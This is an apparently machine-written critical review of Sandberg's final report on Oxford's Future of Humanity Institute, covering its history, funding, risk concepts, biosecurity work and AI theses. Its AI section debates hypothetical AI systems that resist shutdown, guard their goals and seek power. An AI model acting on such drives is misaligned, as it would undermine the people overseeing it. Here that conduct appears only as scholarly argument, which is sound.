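# Anders Sandberg's final report on the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

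## The report, and how FHI was founded, funded and enlarged

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy ("the Faculty"). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and was its only director until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics and other fields, and they worked on what they called big-picture questions: how new technology might change people, which disasters could end human history, and how to reason sensibly about both. The Faculty administered FHI's money, hiring and contracts.

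Most of FHI's vocabulary concerns risk. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. FHI researchers later used "macrostrategy" to mean the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term outcomes.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a 92-page final report, tells the institute's history, reviews its research by topic and ends with advice for anyone who wants to start another. Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006 and was one of the institute's first researchers, calls the report an oral history "from some of its members" and warns in the preamble that it will "not be unbiased, nor complete". Former colleagues gave him input, but the perspective is his own. Oxford's research archive lists Future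 of Humanity Institute (2024) as the publisher, 12 April 2024 as the deposit date and "Reviewed (other)" as the peer review status, which is much weaker than a journal's peer review. The report came out together with the news of the closure, as Pablo (2024) noted a day later in a forum post with the same title.

The fullest outside account is the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2024. It is only partly independent, because Ough quotes Sandberg's report and interviewed Sandberg, Bostrom and several other former staff. Where the two accounts agree, they may be based on the same memories.

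Sandberg knows which grant paid for what and who worked on which project. He is less well placed to judge how much credit FHI deserves for ideas that many people were working on at once, and he half concedes this. FHI was often "not the only early actor", he writes, and many of its outside associates did "the lion's share of field building". Four checks help with his larger claims:

- Does the work date from after FHI's founding in 2005? Bostrom was studying existential risks by 2001, according to Ough, and what he published before the institute existed is not the institute's work.
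- Who employed the authors? FHI had a wide circle of associates, interns and visitors, and some of the papers in the report have authors whose salaries came from elsewhere.
- Has the result held up? A paper can be much cited and wrong.
- Did people outside FHI take it up? Use by strangers is better evidence than use by alumni or by groups with the same funder.

Some dates in Sandberg's report are wrong or misleading. The text says FHI members took part in an AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, but a photo caption 24 pages later dates the conference to January 2016. The caption is wrong, since the organiser's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), gives the dates as 2–5 January 2015. Some footnotes also give the year of a later edition. For example, the text dates the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* to 2008 but the notes date it to 2011, so a reader who used the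 notes to work out who came first would be off by three years.

### The founding

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who became a futurist and philanthropist. In 2005 he gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Ough. The gift created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, and a small part of it paid for FHI, initially for three years.

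Sandberg writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated", but he doesn't explain how Bostrom came to get the grant. According to Ough, Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty, heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. Ough also repeats a story from FHI lore that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but admits that the details are hazy.

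Bostrom wrote on his first web page for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It began modestly, hosted by the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford centre two years older. Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" the centre. The two shared offices in Littlegate House, which housed small university groups.

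Sandberg and Ough both count three researchers hired besides Bostrom in these years, and Sandberg specifies that they were salaried. The online *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four research fellows who had joined by December 2006: Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel. The counts may differ because a project grant paid for one of them. Ough does make mistakes, such as placing Bostrom at Oxford by 2001, when according to the timeline he was lecturing at Yale.

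### The stated method

Sandberg describes a way of working that he thinks typical of FHI. The researchers look for an important question that academics neglect and do enough work on it to show that progress is possible. They then set research directions and attract able people. Once the field can continue without them, they leave it and start on something else. Sandberg compares this to a greenhouse. It is usually called field-building, which means turning a neglected question into a research field with results, an agenda, people, organisations and money.

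This makes credit hard to assign. If a field takes off, people who never worked at FHI will write most of the good papers in it. FHI can then claim credit only for having been early and having persuaded others, and insiders are poor judges of whether it did either.

FHI's early years were also less tidy than the description suggests. The institute had little unrestricted money, and Sandberg says that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". A footnote reproduces an old forum comment from FHI's side, whose writer complains of having "to chase academic funding pots" and worries that private donors will conclude from the resulting papers that the institute lacks focus.

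### From human enhancement to AI

The first big project, ENHANCE, was one of these grants. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve healthy people. FHI and the Uehiro Centre took the part on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg says openly that they planned to produce the "deliverables" and use the shelter of the grant to pursue the questions they cared about.

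Besides enhancement, FHI worked on catastrophic risk and methodology. Sandberg writes that the three interests emerged "gradually", but according to the timeline, Bostrom had already named all three in his speech at FHI's welcome event. Two ideas from the methodological work, observer selection effects and information hazards, recur in FHI's later papers. An observer selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only places and histories with surviving observers can be observed. An information hazard is true information whose spread can cause harm.

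By its own count, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. Forty papers in 20 months is a lot for so few people, though some were probably under way before their authors arrived.

Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and forecasting from which the forum LessWrong later grew, began in November 2006. Sandberg lists it under FHI's outreach, and Ough credits FHI staff with co-founding it. According to the timeline, Robin Hanson started it, with some early support from FHI. Hanson was a professor in the United States and an FHI research associate, and Bostrom, Sandberg and a few colleagues were among 21 early contributors. This evidence supports little more than the claim that FHI helped to start the blog.

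The 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July, was more clearly FHI's own. Participants filled in an informal survey on the chance of various disasters before 2100, and *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* summarises the survey. Sandberg regards the conference and that year's book as a milestone in turning scattered people into an academic community.

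By about 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement. Academics were still interested in the field, but Sandberg and his colleagues had come to think it would matter far less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 FHI held its first conference on AI. It then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety, which is technical research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. Later in the decade FHI added a second focus, AI governance, which is the study and design of the rules, institutions and agreements under which AI is developed and used.

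FHI still did some work for the money after it turned to AI. In May 2013 it announced a collaboration with Amlin, a reinsurance company. Insurers price disasters with a handful of shared computer models, all of them imperfect. If a shared model is wrong, many firms make the same error at once, and a single disaster could cause several to fail. Amlin wanted to know how serious this risk was. The project produced a scoring system for such systemic risk, and FHI's paper on it is report 2015-4 in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. Sandberg judges the work useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute carried it on. Ough writes more bluntly that Amlin's funding obliged FHI to do the research. He also places it in FHI's "early days", although the institute was then eight years old.

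### The money

In a footnote, Sandberg lists FHI's income before the large grants. The Martin School gave £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2m between 2012 and 2014 through a programme on future technology. Amlin gave £0.9m, and a few private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. The future-technology programme also brought in £225,000 "from a private donor", but it is unclear whether the £760,000 includes this sum. Sandberg attributes 60% of the funding for 2005–2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors.

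| Source | If the £760,000 includes the £225,000 | If the £225,000 is extra |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School | £2.5m (60.1%) | £2.5m (57.0%) |
| Amlin | £0.9m (21.6%) | £0.9m (20.5%) |
| Private donors | £0.76m (18.3%) | £0.985m (22.5%) |
| Total | £4.16m | £4.385m |

Either way the shares round to 60/20/20, so the arithmetic is correct. But the split omits the European Union's money for ENHANCE, the €2m grant that the European Research Council awarded in 2015, and that year's grants from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that was distributing money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.

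Sandberg puts those last grants at $1.8m in his main text. The largest item in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* is $1.5m for a research centre under Bostrom, and two other FHI researchers, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, won smaller awards. Not all of the money was FHI's to spend, because the centre was a joint venture with Cambridge. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) names FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as joint recipients. At the exchange rate implied there, $1.8m is about £1.2m. Counting the full £1.2m would reduce the Martin School's share to between 45% and 47%, though some of it was spent after 2016.

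The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became FHI's largest funder. Its staff looked at FHI's accounts before making a grant in March 2017. FHI was then taking in and spending about £1m a year, and "the bulk of its funding" came from academic grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). Sandberg's split includes no academic grants, so it is best read as a breakdown of three early sources rather than of FHI's whole income.

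The sources also differ slightly on when the Oxford Martin School stopped funding FHI. The School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 and its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015, while Sandberg's figures run to 2014. The 2012 date probably refers only to the founding grant.

The 2017 grant was for £1.6m, of which £1m went into reserves. The funder was concerned that junior researchers worked without much guidance, and that extra money might bring steeply diminishing returns because so much of FHI's best work was Bostrom's own. It also thought the institute somewhat weak in machine learning and biotechnology.

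In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI up to £13.3m, the largest donation in the Faculty's history and over three times the total in Sandberg's footnote for 2005–2016. According to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, £6m was to come up front and the rest depended on hiring. By the last update to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, in January 2021, the foundation had committed $12.25m, or about £10m at the exchange rate of its 2017 grant. Sandberg gives the size of the grant as £13.3m but adds in brackets that a large part of it went unspent, which he blames on the Faculty's limits on hiring.

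He also describes the foundation's funding as "generous and unrestricted". That is true of the 2017 grant, which was for general support, but not of the 2018 award, whose largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity research and AI governance. He mentions only these two grants, but Open Philanthropy lists eight to FHI, worth about $20.4m in all, so the institute depended on this funder even more than the report suggests.

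### Expansion to 2019

With the new money, FHI split into teams that largely ran themselves. One worked on biological risks. Another, the Global Priorities Project, advised on policy priorities and was a joint effort with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do the most good. In 2017 FHI started an AI governance programme, which left Oxford in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

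FHI found it harder to hire researchers than to fund them. Sandberg recalls that many people applied, but they tended to be absorbed in narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their research with other people's. So FHI decided to train its own researchers. The Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn and take part in its discussions. This was the training programme included in the 2018 award, and Open Philanthropy later added £1.3m to take on more scholars. FHI also began to fund Oxford doctoral students in fields from law to zoology.

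Sandberg writes that FHI peaked at "around 40 staff", not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors, in the years just before the pandemic. A floor plan from October 2019 shows the office at what he calls the point of maximal density, when Littlegate House had desks in every corner and people stood at research meetings. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. Later that year the Faculty froze FHI's hiring, and by June 2022, according to Ough, headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

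## Existential risk, macrostrategy and biosecurity: the claims and how they hold up

### Which concepts began at FHI

Sandberg writes that many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. He names a dozen, but in his footnotes he traces three of them to papers published before FHI was founded. Existential risk and differential technological development go back to a paper Bostrom published in 2002, and astronomical waste goes back to a 2003 paper that Sandberg calls "pre-FHI".

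Exploratory engineering doesn't belong on the list either. It means using established physics and engineering to work out what a technology could do before anyone can build it. Sandberg credits it to nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's work at FHI. But Drexler didn't join until 2011, and *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), which circulated as a draft in 2007, had already described the method using Drexler's own term for it, "theoretical applied science".

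The idea of whole brain emulation, copying a brain's structure into software, is much older than FHI. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a version of it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). FHI contributed a workshop in May 2007 and the technical roadmap that came out of it the following year.

| Concept | Meaning | Earliest date | From FHI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Risk of extinction or permanent loss of potential | 2002 | No |
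| Differential technological development | Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones | 2002 | No |
| Astronomical waste | Value lost by settling space late or never | 2003 | No |
| Exploratory engineering | Working out what unbuilt technology could do | By 2007 | No |
| Whole brain emulation | Running a copy of a brain as software | By 1988 | Roadmap only |
| Anthropic shadow | Past catastrophes that nobody could have survived to observe | 2010 | Yes, with an outside associate |
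| Information hazard | True information whose spread can cause harm | 2011 | Yes |
| Unilateralist's curse | Too much action when any one agent can act for all | 2012 | Yes |
| Existential hope | The chance that the future turns out far better than expected | 2015 | Yes |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Some level of technology devastates civilisation by default | 2019 | Yes |

The dates for the unilateralist's curse and existential hope come from the Future of Humanity Institute's list of technical reports. The other dates are in Sandberg's notes, except those for exploratory engineering and whole brain emulation.

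FHI produced a good number of concepts, but the ones that define the field are older than the institute. Bostrom had FHI's central ideas before he founded it, which matters for anyone hoping to copy it. He was also not the first to argue that extinction matters because it would end all future generations. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) traces that argument to Carl Sagan in 1983, Derek Parfit in 1984 and Yew-Kwang Ng in 1991.

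Sandberg also calls Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, but at least two earlier books have a claim to that description. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, on the science and ethics of human extinction, in 1996. Leslie is also one of the two people behind the Carter-Leslie Doomsday Argument, as Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) calls it, which holds that our place in the order of human births suggests humanity may not last long. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, a popular book on whether civilisation will survive to 2100. Scholars still cite Rees alongside Bostrom and Ord when introducing the subject, as in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Sandberg's claim holds only if "existential risk" is used in Bostrom's full sense, which covers more than extinction.

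### Astronomical waste and crucial considerations

FHI's macrostrategy grew out of Bostrom's 2003 paper, which started from a form of utilitarianism that adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. On that view, every year's delay in using the universe's resources wastes an astronomical amount of value, because those resources could support an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly, because extinction would eliminate all future value, whereas a delay would eliminate only a small fraction of it.

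Suppose that a spacefaring civilisation would produce the same value every year for a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while one extra percentage point of survival would gain a hundredth, so the extra point is worth ten million years of delay. Even if the billion-year figure is a thousand times too high, the extra point is still worth 10,000 years. Sandberg treats the paper as a model for FHI's method, in which rough numbers can be enough to answer a question if one factor is many orders of magnitude larger than the other.

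The paper also illustrates what FHI researchers called a crucial consideration, a point that radically changes which action looks best. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that the map is upside down. Bostrom argues that the size of the future seems to favour haste, but that the possibility of extinction reverses this advice. Sandberg writes that much of FHI's macrostrategy was a search for more such points. But a researcher who has found one reversal can't know whether there is another still to come.

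*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, criticises calculations that use cumulative risk where they should use the risk in a given period, ignore background risk, or neglect population dynamics. To illustrate the effect of background risk, suppose the risk of extinction stays at 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to last about 500 years, so an extra percentage point of survival this century adds about five years of expected future, rather than the ten million in the invented example.

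The usual reply is that the risk needn't stay that high. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer if it survives. The dispute then depends on how far the risk can fall. Baum and colleagues, two of whom worked at FHI, complained that earlier writers had done little careful empirical work on humanity's long-term paths. FHI did contribute to one part of the question, how much risk would remain from nature alone.

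### How likely is natural extinction?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time that humans have already survived to estimate how high the extinction rate could be. This method accounts for hazards that scientists haven't discovered, which adding up asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). A high rate makes a long history improbable, so they calculated how high the rate would have to be for humanity's survival to have been a one-in-ten or one-in-a-million event.

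| Start of the record | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1-in-10 event | Yearly risk that makes it a 1-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago (early *Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years ago (Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years ago (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The one in ten is the chance of surviving so long at a given rate. The probability that the true rate is that high also depends on what one believed beforehand. The last row needs more caution than the others because it measures the survival of the genus *Homo*, and several of its species died out during that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that a typical hominin species lasted 620,000 to 970,000 years, so 1 in 870,000 looks more like an average than an upper bound.

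The figure of 1 in 87,000 is safer and still strengthens the reply about falling risk. If that annual risk were the only one left, humanity could expect to last 87,000 years. Raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point would then add about 870 expected years, which is far more than five but far less than ten million.

An observer selection effect could undermine these bounds, because scientists might find that their species has a long history even if the risk of extinction were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long it takes a species to develop science. When science arrived by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the effect changed the bounds by less than a factor of two, however low the rate. This is because the few species that developed science in a very dangerous world would have done so early, and so would have a short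 history. The bounds failed only if science took a long and almost fixed time to develop. The researchers thought this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They also compared the bounds with other evidence. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the bounds, since by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years. But the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, left no clear sign of extinctions or population crashes in most related species, and people in South Africa did well before and after it.

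Sandberg writes that the paper makes "a strong case" that human-made risk is higher than natural risk, but the paper calculates bounds only for natural risk. Those bounds are solid for hazards that have stayed constant or declined. For human-made risk, the paper takes John F. Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even, and supposes that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. That gives an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year, well above the natural bounds, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that this side of the argument relies "far more on speculation". Human-made risk is plausibly higher, but nobody has measured the two against each other.

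### The anthropic shadow and its critics

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that estimates from the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had given an extreme version of the argument in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival for that long can't rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

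Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. Suppose that each period of history has a chance *p* of a huge eruption, that life survives an eruption with chance *q*, and that geologists find *k* eruptions in *n* periods. The chance of this record, with life surviving throughout, is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k. The last factor does not depend on *p*, so it does not affect the estimate of *p*. The best estimate is the observed frequency, k/n, as it would be for heads in a series of coin tosses.

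The estimated eruption rate needs an upward correction only if one takes survival for granted and asks what record survivors would find. One then divides the probability of the record by the chance of survival, (1 − p + pq)^n, where p is the chance of an eruption in each period, q is the chance of surviving an eruption, and n is the number of periods. If geologists found eruptions in 10% of periods and half of all eruptions were fatal, the estimate would rise from 10% to 18%. Thomas objects that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this evidence cancels the correction.

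*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022), posted on an online forum, had reached much the same conclusion, though Crisford warned that he might well be missing something. Sandberg mentions no dispute in his report and presents the shadow as a bias that will distort many risk estimates unless researchers correct for it. The critics seem to have the better argument, though it depends on treating one's own existence as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers reject. If Thomas is right, the simple bounds on natural extinction, another FHI result, need no correction, which strengthens them.

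### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg published the main paper on this problem in 2016. The problem arises when one person alone can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or trying to alter the climate. Suppose such an action would do harm, and each of five well-meaning agents has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%. With ten agents, it is 65%.

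This can happen even if no one involved is reckless. To bring the group's risk back down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut their own chance of error to about 2%. Requiring a majority vote works much better, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents err independently. Agents who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the risk would be 10% regardless of the number of agents, and a vote wouldn't lower it. The proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity" under which agents defer to the group, would also hold back a lone agent who is right. Sandberg says institutions for coordinating such decisions would be preferable.

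### Biosecurity

These ideas were used most directly in biology. A paper on a pathogen may help both vaccine designers and attackers, and any laboratory that knows the result can publish it. Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett, Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Gigi Gronvall applied the work on information hazards to biotechnology in 2019. According to Sandberg, FHI researchers also helped other organisations with their policies on hazardous information.

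In 2020 Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked which kinds of actor pose the most biological risk as technology advances. They modeled an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. When there are many difficult steps, almost no one can complete them except the few actors with large resources. If technology removes steps or makes them easier, weaker actors account for more of the risk because there are so many of them. The model helps in thinking about priorities but doesn't estimate the chance of an attack.

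Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) wrote the best-known biosecurity paper in Sandberg's account, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*. They tried to separate the effects of measures that governments had often introduced together. They studied 41 countries, 34 of them European, from 22 January to 30 May 2020. Two researchers independently recorded when each country introduced each measure. The team used cases and deaths to infer the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and related its changes to the measures in force. They assumed that each measure cuts the reproduction number by a percentage that could differ between countries.

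| Measure | Reduction in the reproduction number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% |

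Together the measures cut the reproduction number by 77%. The most important finding for policy was that stay-at-home orders added little once the other measures were in place. Brauner and colleagues concluded that closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would probably have been enough to make the epidemic shrink. But the margin was thin, because applying their central estimates to a starting value of 3.3 gives about 0.97, and an epidemic shrinks only when the number is below 1.

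The ranking of the measures was fairly stable when the team reran the analysis under 206 different conditions. But the data are observational. Most countries closed schools and universities almost simultaneously, so the model can't separate their effects, and people may have voluntarily become more careful just as governments acted. The team tested for such hidden influences but said the tests couldn't give certainty. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later compared models with voluntary behaviour in mind.

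FHI shares the credit for the paper, which has 19 authors and lists FHI among 19 affiliations. Outside experts took the work seriously. Seth Flaxman, Swapnil Mishra and Samir Bhatt, who had built the earlier model that Brauner's team extended and criticised, all joined the follow-up paper, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021).

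Sandberg says that the 2020 paper became one of the ten "most widely referenced" in the history of the journal *Science*, but gives neither a source nor a measure. If he means citations in academic papers, the claim is almost certainly false, since the journal's most cited articles, such as the 2004 report on graphene, have tens of thousands. He may have meant an online attention score, which counts news stories and social media posts. The claim isn't safe to repeat without knowing which measure he used.

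### Influence on British and UN policy

Sandberg writes that Ord's *The Precipice* has influenced policy in the United Kingdom and at the UN. One piece of his evidence is that the prime minister quoted it at the UN General Assembly. Boris Johnson did quote Ord there, but he named neither the book nor FHI. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble" in Ord's words. He used the image to support his government's existing policy on climate change ahead of the Glasgow summit, and his four requests concerned coal, cars, cash and trees. He mentioned COVID-19 as a case of gloomy scientists being proved right, but proposed nothing on engineered pandemics or on existential risk in general.

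According to Sandberg's notes, Ord wrote "Existential risks to humanity" for the UN's *Human Development Report 2020* (pages 106 to 111). The piece is evidence that Ord had access to the UN, and it presented the concept to development officials under Ord's own name, but it doesn't show that the UN adopted the concept as policy. Sandberg adds that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office, but doesn't say what came of the advice.

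*Future Proof* (2021), a set of proposals for making Britain more resilient to extreme risks, came closest to detailed policy work. Sandberg says that FHI co-wrote it, which is fair, since Ord is the first of its 11 authors and Nelson and Lewis of the biosecurity team are among the others. A separate organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, published it. FHI also issued its own proposals for a national institute for biological security in 2020 and for a new approach to government risk management in 2021. Sandberg's evidence that ministers listened is a favourable mention of *Future Proof* in a speech by the Paymaster General. He gives no reference for the speech and names no recommendation that the government carried out.

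## AI safety and AI governance: the claims and how they hold up

### The book and its two theses

*Superintelligence* (2014), which grew out of the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk, made FHI known outside academia. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers alongside them. An early manuscript went to guests at the institute's January 2011 conference, whose speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded AI company DeepMind. The book became a New York Times bestseller. According to Ough, Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI a year later, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk.

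Two theses support the book's argument. Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized" them, which is accurate because both ideas already existed. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named and defined the two ideas, and credited Omohundro in a footnote for "pioneering" work on the second.

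The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, so we can't infer from it how likely a real AI is to have a dangerous goal, only that a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

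Vincent Müller, a former FHI researcher, and his co-author Cannon object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, they argue, a machine would need general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, so a machine that surpasses people at everything should be able to do so too. Müller and Cannon conclude that if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout, one of the premises is false.

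Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI could reflect on its goal and still keep it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to protecting ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal. Häggström allows for special cases, such as a stronger AI offering it a huge number of paperclips for switching, and he leaves open what would follow if there are objective moral truths.

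The reply works against the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals. But part of it is true by definition, because if the machine did switch for ethical reasons, Häggström would conclude that its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. This protects the thesis but makes it less useful for predicting real systems, whose goals come from training and may not be so simple.

### Would an AI seek power?

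The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. A machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't calculate when it is off.

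Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual argument slides between three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The case for catastrophe depends on the last of these, and Thorstad argues that the usual defences don't establish it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are mostly small. In one, a program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad also asked a chatbot, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and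 it refused on moral grounds.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) had partially defended the thesis a year earlier, in answer to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow and a 2024 paper by Thorstad. It assumes that an agent always chooses whatever best serves its goals and that an outsider knows nothing about those goals. In an invented example with three possible outcomes, one choice keeps two of them open and the other leads only to the third, so a random set of goals favours the first choice two times in three. If the first choice keeps open 99 outcomes out of 100, the figure is 99%. But if one choice leads to outcomes A or B and the other to C or D, neither gives more power, so the theory makes no prediction. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but often predicts little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

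This supports Thorstad's first claim and, for very powerful agents, some of the second. It doesn't settle the third, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves. Thorstad's chatbot test is weak evidence, because a model may answer a question one way and act differently when it has a task and the tools to carry it out.

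### Drexler's alternative and the agents of 2026

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), also published by FHI, argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with a goal. It proposed that AI could instead develop into a comprehensive set of services, each doing a limited task such as translation, design or planning. One service would be to develop new services, so the technology could improve quickly without any machine rewriting itself to pursue its own ends. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler used the orthogonality thesis to argue against the instrumental convergence thesis. If high intelligence can go with any goal, he reasoned, it can go with limited goals that give no reason to gather resources. He warned that services could still empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

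Sandberg writes that Drexler's 2019 report "prefigured many of the later developments", but his only reference for this is Drexler's own assessment. The AI agents of 2026 partly support the claim. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-open question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. A large pool of agents working on one assigned task is much closer to Drexler's picture than to a single mind with a lifelong goal. But one heading in his report reads "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and AI companies now compete to sell general-purpose agents.

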